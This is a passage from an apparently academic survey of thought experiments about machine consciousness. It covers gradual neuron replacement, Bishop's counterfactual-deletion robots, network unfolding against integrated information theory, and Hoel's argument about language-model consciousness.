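Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for the chip test. Some theorists think experience depends on how a brain's parts interact at a scale between single cells and outward behaviour, whatever the brain is made of. A company that replaced a whole brain at once might produce something that behaved normally but worked differently inside. If surgeons instead had to connect each chip to the remaining tissue, some of these differences might show up. The test would then check whether the chips preserve the right organisation. Only someone who already thought this organisation was enough for experience could take it as a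 test of consciousness.

### A theorist with a silicon brain

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines the operation being performed on Giulio Tononi, who firmly believes that it would end his experience. Tononi is the neuroscientist behind integrated information theory, which holds that even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary digital computer would experience nothing.

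Tiny robots enter Tononi's brain through his bloodstream without his knowledge. They study each neuron, take over its connections and pass its signals to an external computer, which works out what the neuron would have done. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also simulates the connections among them, so the robots gradually become unnecessary. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so he continues to defend the theory and insist that he is conscious.

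Then someone shows him a scan of his own head. His neurons are inactive, and a computer is producing everything he says. He has three options:

- He can refuse to believe the scan.
- He can accept that he is not conscious.
- He can give up the view that a digital simulation can't be conscious.

Shanahan dismisses the first option because the scan is accurate. He thinks the second is very unlikely, since Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have written that consciousness "is the one fact I am absolutely certain of". Whatever causes Tononi to say this has an equivalent in the simulation, so Twin Tononi will change his mind about simulations. The real Tononi would then have to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

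This may be a good prediction of what Twin Tononi would say, but it is poor evidence that he is right. By stipulation, he reacts to the scan exactly as the real Tononi would react to a convincing forgery. If one of them abandons the theory because of the scan, both do, including the one whose neurons are all still working. We therefore can't learn from the change of mind whether a simulation is conscious. Knowing the outcome of the operation doesn't help the patient, just as knowing about the switch didn't help Dave.

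Shanahan next imagines control returning from the computer to the neurons. Someone tortures Tononi while he is Twin Tononi. Then his neurons start working again, with their connections updated to match the changes in the simulation. He remembers the torture and complains. If his theory is right, he felt nothing during the torture. He could consistently say that his memories are false but that having them is horrible enough. Shanahan therefore offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with a promise to erase the memories before he returns to his neurons. According to the theory, he would be paid for feeling nothing. Shanahan expects that nobody would accept, however poor they were or however committed to the theory.

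He is probably right, but a refusal would show only that people are not certain of their theories. Someone who was 95% sure that the simulation felt nothing would still see a one in twenty chance of real torture, and could sensibly turn down $10,000. Unlike an argument about faded colours, the offer does show how much a person would risk on the claim that silicon feels nothing.

Shanahan's last argument concerns how Tononi knows that he is conscious. Shanahan says that a person's claim to be conscious is legitimate only if their consciousness helps to cause it. Tononi's theory bases consciousness on integrated information, a measurable feature of the brain. Shanahan can imagine a system that measured this feature in itself and announced the result. If engineers rebuilt it from digital parts that lacked the feature, it would correctly announce that it was not conscious. But people don't decide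 whether they are conscious by measuring anything in their brains. Tononi and his twin both claim to be conscious through matching chains of cause and effect, so Shanahan concludes that Tononi's claim is no better justified than his twin's.

The argument would count equally against a theory based on metabolism or cell chemistry, since nobody checks those before claiming to be in pain. A biological theorist can give the answer Block gave about microtubules. A person's neurons help cause what he says about his experience whether or not he knows anything about neurons, just as a thermometer can be reliable even if its owner doesn't know it contains alcohol. On this view, Tononi's claim has the right kind of cause and his twin's doesn't, though neither could tell by introspection which of the two he was.

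## Replacing working parts with recordings

Chalmers changes what a brain is made of and keeps its functional organisation. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, instead takes a robot that supposedly sees red and removes its functional organisation a little at a time, while everything it actually does stays the same.

The counterfactuals in Bishop's title are facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as how a part would have responded to an input that never arrived. Functional organisation includes such facts, but he argues that they can't affect experience.

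### The counting machine

Bishop starts from an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Suppose a machine without inputs goes through the states X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z, and a car's milometer counts from 1 to 6. If we label 1 and 4 as X, 2 and 5 as Y, and 3 and 6 as Z, the milometer goes through the same sequence as the machine, and each of its states leads to the next. A rock also keeps changing in tiny ways without returning to exactly the same state, so we can label its states in the same way. If the right sequence of states were enough for experience, a rock could have any experience a computer could have.

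Chalmers answered that the milometer copies only one run. A machine with inputs would have behaved differently if the inputs had been different, and nothing in the milometer corresponds to the transitions the machine didn't use. Bishop therefore tries to show that unused transitions make no difference to experience.

### Deleting what the robot doesn't use

Bishop's robot, R1, runs a program with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious being. A red square stays in front of its camera, and the robot repeatedly reports the colour. We assume it has a vivid experience of red. Because the input is fixed, the program follows a single path. Bishop deletes the branches it doesn't take, one at a time, until he has R2, which goes through one fixed sequence whatever is in front of its camera.

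A simple machine shows what the deletions remove. Alan Turing described a wheel with three positions that clicks to a new one every second unless someone applies a brake. A wheel with two positions, A and B, is enough here. It has four possible transitions, and a run with the brake off uses two of them.

| Position | Brake | Used in the run? | Next position, original wheel | Next position, after both deletions |
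|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | yes | B | B |
| A | on | no | A | B |
| B | off | yes | A | A |
| B | on | no | B | A |

After one deletion, the brake works in only one of the two positions, and after both it doesn't work at all. As long as nobody touches the brake, the wheel alternates between A and B exactly as before.

Deleting unused transitions is harder in a system with many parts. If another part sometimes applied the brake during the run, the wheel might use all four transitions, leaving none to delete. An engineer would instead have to replace the wheel with a device that plays back a recording of its positions. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how the gradual change would work in such a system, but he grants that something like it is possible.

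Functionalists then face a dilemma:

- If the experience of red survives every deletion, a system that merely replays one sequence can have it. By Putnam's reasoning, so can a rock.
- If the experience doesn't survive, it fades or suddenly vanishes somewhere in the series, although every robot goes through the same states as the one before it.

Bishop finds the second result implausible, because neighbouring robots differ only in a transition that neither of them makes. He concludes that R1 and R2 would have the same experience. Since he thinks this would mean that everything has experience, he rejects functionalism.

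### How the case differs from Chalmers's

| | Chalmers's series | Bishop's series |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts are made of | changes | can stay the same |
| The states the system goes through | same | same |
| What the parts would do with other inputs | same | changes |

R2 is not a functional isomorph of R1, so organisational invariance implies nothing about what R2 experiences. The principle allows systems that aren't isomorphs to share experiences. Someone could therefore accept it and still believe that R2 sees red, but would then need another way to avoid attributing experiences to rocks.

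One could also argue that the replacement does change what actually happens. The part goes through the same states, but the recording now causes its changes, where signals from other parts caused them in the original machine.

Other versions of the case are meant to keep the causes the same too. The blog post *dancing pixies* (2009) describes one of Bishop's, in which a code optimiser keeps every conditional check in the program and removes only the code that would have run if a check had come out differently. The robot still checks its input and acts on the result.

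In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagined recording every neuron in a person's brain during an experience and playing the activity back into the same neurons. For *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the same group simulated a visual system with five cortical neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. The group recorded the response to green, then connected each neuron to a device that compared its voltage with the recording and injected current to correct any difference.

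Under red light, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. Under green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the device injected nothing. The neurons affected one another as usual, but the network could no longer respond differently to another colour. A functionalist who thinks this network's computation produces an experience of green seems forced to say that the device can alter or end the experience without doing anything.

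### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers that the deletions turn R1 into a "wind-up" system. He thinks this would gradually destroy its beliefs and other cognitive states. The argument against fading qualia depends on those states staying the same, so it doesn't apply here. Joe is strange because he clearly judges that he sees bright red when he doesn't, whereas a robot partway to R2 may be losing its judgements along with its experience.

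Bishop had tried to answer this kind of reply in advance. Suppose R1's camera connection breaks, and the memory that holds its current image gets stuck on the red square. R1 will report red whatever is in front of it, just as R2 does. But its program is intact and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be unchanged. Bishop concludes that insensitivity to input doesn't in itself affect experience.

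Chalmers agrees that a system can be conscious without being sensitive to its surroundings. He says the relevant test is whether its cognitive processes would respond differently if they received different signals, and R1's still would. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person, and a humanoid programmed to go through one particular series of brain states, and finds it most plausible that only the first two are conscious.

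Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how a mere disposition could affect experience, but he says it is just as hard to see how any physical property could. If the laws connecting physical properties to experience are contingent, he argues, they might involve dispositions. This shows that his position is possible, but an opponent could use the same argument to show that experience might depend on carbon.

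### Chrisley on unused dispositions

In *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley (2006) takes Bishop to argue that functionalists can't be physicalists, because they let experience depend on things that never happen. He replies that ordinary physical explanation routinely relies on counterfactuals. He also argues that systems that differ in what they would do must differ in some actual property. For example, disabling the brake on Turing's wheel requires removing or altering a real part. Bishop's robots therefore differ physically even though they go through the same states.

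Chrisley also objects that if unused transitions were irrelevant, computational states couldn't explain anything, even in computing. A calculator that shows 12 when you enter 5 + 7 is adding only if it would have shown 13 for 5 + 8. Bishop could answer that adding is a general ability, while an experience happens at a particular time. Chrisley suggests that some experience may involve dispositions. On one theory of perception, what you perceive depends partly on what you expect to sense if you move, and he explains such expectations as dispositions to produce the corresponding states.

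*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) includes counterfactuals in its definition of when a machine has a brain's organisation. The machine must respond as the brain would to internal changes as well as to inputs. A recording of one run fails this test because changing one recorded value doesn't change the values that follow.

Even if Chrisley is right that every difference in dispositions is a physical difference, that difference may not matter to experience. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses the philosopher Derek Shiller's case of a person standing next to a bomb that is very likely to explode at every millisecond but, by luck, never does. The bomb changes what her brain is likely to do next, because the brain will probably be destroyed, yet she seems to be conscious. A functionalist could reply by counting only dispositions that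 depend on the brain's internal features, but Shiller then imagines tiny bombs at the synapses.

The post suggests that functionalists could instead base experience on the causal relations that actually hold between a system's states. This would still distinguish a laptop from a wall. Experience could end when a recording takes over, because the parts would no longer affect one another, and could survive when the code optimiser removes unused code. But functionalists would have to give up the view that running the right program is what matters, because which program a system runs depends partly on how it would respond to other inputs.

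### Bartlett on idle parts of the brain

In *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, Bartlett discusses a similar case that Michael Antony described in 1994. Sam is in pain, and a signal is travelling from the active region of his brain to the region that plans actions. Before the signal arrives, a device disables the planning region. Many functionalists think being in pain involves being disposed to seek relief. If they are right, disabling an idle region could end Sam's pain. Antony thought that interfering with unused parts of a system couldn't affect its experience at that moment.

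Bartlett finds this intuition appealing but doesn't think it settles the matter. Functionalists distinguish the brain activity central to the pain from the other conditions that must hold for that activity to count as pain. They include the planning region's readiness among those conditions, so they can say that the region matters even when it is idle. Bartlett calls the result a stalemate, and functionalists can give Bishop the same answer.

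To break the stalemate, Bartlett proposes that a change in an experience you are attending to immediately causes a change in how you are disposed to think, feel or act. Suppose Sam's pain is making him grimace. Disabling the planning region can't immediately stop the grimace, because that region plays no part in producing it. But if the pain had ended, we would expect the grimace to stop or change. Bartlett concludes that Sam is still in pain.

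A functionalist could reply that Sam's dispositions have changed at once, since he can no longer plan to fetch an aspirin. But Bartlett's principle requires the change in experience to cause a change in dispositions, and here losing that disposition was supposed to end the pain.

Bartlett concludes that an experience doesn't need any particular functional role. This is compatible with organisational invariance, the view that the right organisation is enough for an experience. But his principle closely resembles the noticing principle, so someone who uses the noticing principle against fading qualia will find it awkward to reject Bartlett's. If she accepts his conclusion, she has less reason to say that deleting unused transitions would end an experience.

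### Mallah's partial brain

In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah accepts that Bishop's deletions would reduce consciousness. He compares them to removing parts of a brain and supplying the remaining parts with the signals the missing ones would have sent. He argues that as the brain gets smaller, its consciousness can't stay the same and couldn't plausibly vanish all at once, so it must become more and more partial.

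His example is a person adding 23 and 45. The whole brain works out that the answer is 68 and that there is nothing to carry. A partial brain might handle only the tens, thinking "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and receive a signal that there is nothing to carry. It believes it has done the whole sum and has no information to the contrary. It has fewer thoughts than the whole brain, but those that remain are no fainter.

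Mallah says that, for a functionalist, a part that plays back a recording is equivalent to a missing part with the right signals at its edges. Bishop's series would then lead to a gradual loss of consciousness that the subject can't detect.

Mallah's *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) gives a related answer to Tim Maudlin, who argued in 1989 that disconnecting a computer's unused machinery shouldn't affect its consciousness while it runs on its normal input. Mallah replies that a computer that works properly only on the right input can still carry out a computation, and perhaps be conscious, if it checks the input at every step, while a system that only replays the right activity can't. This suggests that Bishop's optimised robot might be conscious even if R2 isn't.

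Mallah's defence of functionalism doesn't protect Chalmers's argument. If the parts that form beliefs are intact and the visual parts are missing, the subject will believe it sees when it doesn't. Chalmers's reply, that beliefs disappear along with experience, fails for this subject. An opponent of functionalism can also use both replies. She can say that silicon gradually destroys beliefs while preserving behaviour, or that only the remaining neurons are conscious, so Joe's experience becomes partial instead of faint.

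### Whether Chalmers can accept fading here

Suppose engineers replace only Dave's visual areas with recordings, and for one minute he looks at an apple just like the one he saw during the recording. The rest of his brain works normally and receives its usual signals, so he judges that he sees bright red.

A defender of the gradual argument could say that the subject sees red, and that his experience will end only when later replacements destroy his judgements. This would avoid any mismatch between his experience and his judgements. But the defender would have to hold that colour experience doesn't depend on the organisation of the visual areas, although Chalmers allows that it may depend mostly on a small part of the visual cortex.

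She could instead say that Dave no longer sees red but mistakenly believes he does. This is consistent with the argument about Joe, because Chalmers claims only that such a mistake is implausible in someone with no functional pathology. Dave now has such a pathology, since his visual areas would send the signals for red even if someone handed him a lime. This is a fault even when the signals happen to match what he is looking at. Joe has no such fault, because he would respond correctly to any colour.

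But during that minute, Dave reasons and talks as sensibly as ever, and no amount of attention would reveal his mistake to him. The defender accepts that Dave has lost a vivid experience without noticing, so she can't call Joe's mistake absurd just because Joe is attentive and thinks clearly. She has to say that dispositions matter to self-knowledge in a way that neurons don't. This has some support, since we ordinarily count losing the ability to tell red from green as a fault in a person's vision. An opponent can reply that the loss is a fault in detecting colours, which doesn't settle whether it would affect the person's experience or their knowledge of it.

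## Replacing a looped network with a one-way network

Bishop's later robots go through the same states as the original but can't respond differently to other inputs. Neuroscientists have discussed a swap that instead preserves the responses and changes what happens inside. They use it to ask whether any experiment could show that consciousness depends on loops in the brain.

Computer scientists call a network recurrent if its signals can loop back to units they have already passed through, and feedforward if they travel only one way. A recurrent network and a feedforward network can give the same outputs, but they aren't functional isomorphs, because their parts affect one another differently. Organisational invariance therefore implies nothing about whether they have the same experiences.

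### Unfolding a network over three steps

A recurrent network's next state depends on its current state and its current input:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, x(t) is the input, and f is the rule that combines them. For example, a single unit might work like a push-button light. An input of 1 switches the light between on and off, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the light is off at first and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1.

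| Rule | Result | In the looped network | In the one-way network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(1) = f(s(0), x(0)) | on | the unit computes this | copy 1 computes this |
| s(2) = f(s(1), x(1)) | on | the same unit, using its own last state | copy 2, using the state of copy 1 |
| s(3) = f(s(2), x(2)) | off | the same unit, using its own last state | copy 3, using the state of copy 2 |

Substituting each line into the next gives s(3) = f(f(f(s(0), x(0)), x(1)), x(2)). The looped network applies f three times with one unit, while the one-way network applies it once with each of three units. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) describes the general method, in which an engineer copies all the units and connections once for each time step, so the new network needs as many layers as the run has steps.

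A fourth input would require a fourth copy. Each press affects the light from then on, so no fixed number of copies could replace a light that runs indefinitely. The copies also respond differently to damage. If someone jams the looped unit in the "on" state, the light stays on at every later step, but if someone jams copy 1, the other copies still respond to the button. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* makes the similar point that unfolded networks in general tend to behave differently from the originals once someone interferes with them.

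The same work suggests that unfolding a network the size of a brain might take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds. Copying the network for each update may take less. If one update per millisecond were enough, a one-second run of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would need 1,000 copies, or 10<sup>14</sup> units. A lookup table, which lists an answer for every possible sequence of inputs, grows much faster. For the push-button light, 100 steps would require 100 copies of the unit but a table with 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) rows.

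### Why loops matter to integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, the unwitting patient in Shanahan's story, introduced integrated information theory in 2004. As Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory*, the current version starts from six properties it treats as true of every experience, such as being a unified whole. The theory then describes what a physical system must be like to have corresponding properties.

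Integrated information theory uses a quantity called system integrated information to determine where consciousness arises. This quantity measures how much the current state of a whole system reveals about the system's previous and next states, beyond what its parts reveal separately. To calculate it, one divides the system where the division loses the least information and measures the loss. According to the theory, a region of matter is conscious only if its system integrated information is higher than that of every overlapping region.

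If two units switch each other on, cutting either connection loses information about what the pair will do next. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch explain that a feedforward network is different because its first layer gets input only from outside the network and its last layer has no effect on any unit within it. The network therefore doesn't act on itself as a whole. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that a purely feedforward system always scores zero and can't be conscious, however complex its behaviour.

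The theory has inspired some successful experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain and record the electrical response. In conscious people the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. Barrett and colleagues say these results also fit weaker versions of the theory and arguably some of its rivals. They add that nobody has calculated the theory's measures for a real physical system, so researchers have had to use stand-ins.

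### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, claim that no such experiment could support the theory. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that depend on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring brain activity or other inner workings.
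4. Scientists can't assume in advance that certain inner workings indicate consciousness, because they are trying to find out which ones do.

If the theory's defenders accept that the feedforward system is conscious, the theory is false. If they deny that the system is conscious, they rely on a difference that no experiment could confirm, so Doerig and colleagues say the theory is outside science. Doerig and colleagues apply the same argument to Lamme's theory of vision, which also bases consciousness on recurrent activity.

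Doerig and colleagues' main example is a surgical implant. Surgeons replace the recurrent auditory areas of a woman's brain with a feedforward device that receives and sends the same signals. The rest of her brain works as before, so she still says she enjoys the sound of rain. The example assumes that surgeons could isolate these areas from the rest of her brain. Doerig and colleagues think the argument works even if surgeons couldn't, since one could in principle unfold the whole brain.

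The swap can also be run in the other direction. An engineer can insert a recurrent device into a feedforward network and add layers that cancel its effect on the output. With the right device, the system could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. If scientists repeatedly found that loops were active when people reported an experience and inactive when they didn't, they might reasonably treat loops as evidence of experience in a new case. Doerig and colleagues explain such findings differently. Looped networks usually need fewer neurons than one-way networks, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, so brains would probably have loops whether or not consciousness required them. The correlation could therefore be misleading, though it might still provide some evidence.

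### The general substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel argue in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021) that the problem affects far more theories. In their account, an experimenter uses a theory to predict what a system experiences from data about its inner workings, and also infers what it experiences from its reports or behaviour. An experiment counts against the theory when the prediction and the inference disagree.

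Their argument requires internal data and reports to be independent, meaning that for any two sets of internal data and any report, there could be two systems, one with each set of internal data, that both give that report. They also assume that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything.

1. A theory predicts that a system with internal data i sees red and that one with internal data j experiences nothing.
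2. By independence, both systems could report seeing red.
3. The experimenter uses only the reports, so she infers the same experience in both.
4. At least one prediction therefore disagrees with her inference.

They show that a pair like this exists for every possible report, and conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

A theory could avoid this by making its predictions depend entirely on the reports. Behaviourism, for example, equates being conscious with behaving in certain ways. But then prediction and inference could never differ, so the theory would be untestable.

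The independence assumption is very strong. What a person says depends on what happens in her brain, so the two sorts of data seem independent only if we include systems very unlike people. One could respond by trusting only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel object that we could then learn nothing about consciousness from animal behaviour, even if an animal acted as if in pain while a theory predicted that it felt nothing. They add that scientists might find suitable pairs within human brains or produce them, for instance by brain stimulation.

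These are good reasons not to ignore animals, but we can give a report less weight without ignoring it. An octopus's guarding of a wound is some evidence of pain. If engineers design a machine to give the same answers as a person, its answers are weaker evidence, because the design explains them whether or not the machine feels anything.

### Whether functionalist theories escape

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a change in internal data doesn't always change a theory's prediction. His example is a tollbooth controller with eight functional states, built once with feedback and once without. The circuit with feedback might record a state as 100 and the one without might record the corresponding state as 111. A theory based only on how states relate to inputs, outputs and one another counts these as the same state, so it predicts the same experience for both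 circuits.

Ganesh calls such theories Level-1 functionalism. He proves that no swap can refute them, because any swap that preserves the output for every input also preserves the states that matter under these theories. The proof does not cover theories that distinguish the two circuits by how they encode their states.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, answers that Ganesh has only moved to the other side of the dilemma, because if predictions always change together with inferences, nothing can count against the theory. Ganesh had tried to preempt this objection by pointing out that an output doesn't reveal the whole functional state behind it. For example, two machines might both display "ready" now but respond differently to the next button press.

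Both have a point. A Level-1 theory can make a prediction that goes beyond what a system has reported so far. But if we knew how the system would answer every sequence of inputs, we would also know all the functional states the theory uses, so no further facts about its inner workings could conflict with the theory.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* also finds this kind of functionalism incomplete, but for a different reason. If we define states only by the outputs they would lead to, a recurrent network, its unfolded version and a lookup table all have the same structure. The definition rules out the possibility that recurrence or some other inner process matters. Kanai and Ma's own definition therefore also covers responses to internal changes.

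Chalmers defines organisation to include the internal parts, so Ganesh's proof doesn't support a theory on which that organisation is necessary for experience. The proof doesn't count against organisational invariance either, because that principle only requires this organisation to be sufficient for experience.

### Replies from integrated information theorists

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, accepts that two systems can behave identically but differ in experience. In her view, consciousness depends on a system's causal structure rather than on what it does. She argues that we can test theories only on healthy adult humans, because first-person experience confirms that their reports are accurate. Nothing confirms the unfolded system's reports in the same way.

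Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that the theory undermines this evidence. If experience can vary while everything measurable stays the same, they say, then experience doesn't influence what people report, so we can't trust reports about it. But the theory's six starting properties rely on such reports. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raise the related worry that if an unconscious system could do everything we do, it is hard to see what consciousness is for or why it would have helped our ancestors survive.

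These objections go slightly too far. Loops may help cause a person's reports even though a network without loops could produce the same words, just as a battery drives one clock even though a spring could drive another that keeps the same time. Albantakis can therefore say that experience influences human reports. It is harder for her to explain how we know that our own reports are accurate, since the unfolded system would produce the same claim about its own reports.

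*When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the dispute is partly about how finely to describe functions. Integrated information theory allows consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract network structure, so one could see it as a form of functionalism. Its critics also call themselves functionalists, but they describe functions much more coarsely.

### Language models

Hoel uses the substitution argument to conclude that today's language models aren't conscious. He considers a basic model that doesn't learn after its release. A feedforward network with one hidden layer could approximate its responses as closely as we like, and a lookup table could reproduce that network's responses. He says the swap refutes any theory on which the model is conscious but the table isn't. A theory on which both are conscious must be based only on their responses, which makes it untestable.

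To conclude from this that the model isn't conscious, Hoel assumes that the true theory of consciousness is testable. Someone who thinks it might not be can accept the rest of his argument and remain undecided about whether the model is conscious.

Hoel also has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to people. He answers that people learn continually, and that no unchanging system can replace one that learns. But he defines an unchanging system as one that can't give different outputs to identical inputs at different times, apart from random variation and changes that its inputs didn't cause. The push-button light isn't unchanging by that definition, since the same press turns it on and then off. So Hoel either needs a stricter definition or has to accept that a system can avoid the argument just by remembering one press, which has little to do with learning in any ordinary sense.

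### What the same reports can show

| | Chalmers's switch | Unfolding |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | fine-grained organisation, and so behaviour | inputs and outputs |
| What changes | the material | the internal organisation |
| The supposed problem | an attentive person misses a change in her own experience | no experiment could reveal a difference in experience |
| The conclusion | experience stays the same | the theory is false or untestable |

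Chalmers's conclusion rests on the noticing principle as well as the sameness of the reports. The unfolding argument has no such premise about the subject, so it can't show that the looped and one-way networks have the same experience. At most it shows that we couldn't find out whether they do.

Suppose two students give identical answers in a mathematics exam. One worked them out, and the other memorised an answer sheet covering every question the examiner could ask. The examiner can't tell the students apart by their answers, but that doesn't show that working things out is irrelevant to understanding mathematics.

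Doerig and colleagues conclude that science should explain consciousness by what it does. This is reasonable advice if we want testable theories, but it isn't evidence that a system's inner workings make no difference to consciousness.

Chalmers's switch preserves the processing behind Dave's judgements, but unfolding a whole brain preserves only what the person says and does. An opponent could therefore hold that the new system makes no judgements, and so isn't mistaken about its experience.

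### Cerullo's use of fading and dancing qualia

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, had already used Chalmers's cases to argue against integrated information theory. Tiny robots replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each robot delivers the usual signals, which a feedforward program on an ordinary digital computer calculates and sends by radio. Cerullo says the theory implies that the resulting hybrid isn't conscious, so the person's experience must fade or suddenly vanish while her behaviour stays the same. In his version of the dancing qualia case, the robots switch the neurons off and on, and parts of her experience disappear and return.

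Cerullo says the person would be aware of the fading but unable to report it. This claim has the same problem as Searle's story of the trapped patient, so the argument is stronger if the person notices nothing.

The number of neurons the robots have replaced also matters. A half-replaced brain needn't score zero under the theory, because the remaining neurons still form loops. The theory says that the region with the highest score is the conscious one, and which region that is could change abruptly. Suppose the whole brain scores 10 and a smaller region within it scores 9. If replacing neurons outside that region gradually lowers the score of the whole, the smaller region becomes the conscious one as soon as the whole drops below 9. A defender of the theory could therefore explain a sudden loss of some experiences without a sudden change in any score. But the person would still be conscious,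 and she would still report having the experiences she had lost.

The sound implant gives Cerullo a clearer case. Suppose a switch connects either the woman's own hearing areas or the feedforward device to the rest of her brain. If her experience of sound depends on loops in the hearing areas, it should come and go as someone flips the switch. The rest of her brain keeps its organisation and receives the same signals, so she judges that the rain sounds the same throughout. Anyone who finds dancing qualia absurd should find this absurd too.

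But the same reasoning applies if the implant is a vast lookup table that sends the right signals. The noticing principle would imply that she still hears the rain, even though the table shares almost none of the organisation of the areas it replaced. Someone who accepts this must conclude that the internal organisation of the hearing areas doesn't matter to the experience of sound, as long as their signals to the rest of the brain stay the same. Someone who denies that she still hears the rain must allow that a clear-thinking person can lose her hearing without noticing, and then needs another reason to say that this couldn't happen with silicon neurons.
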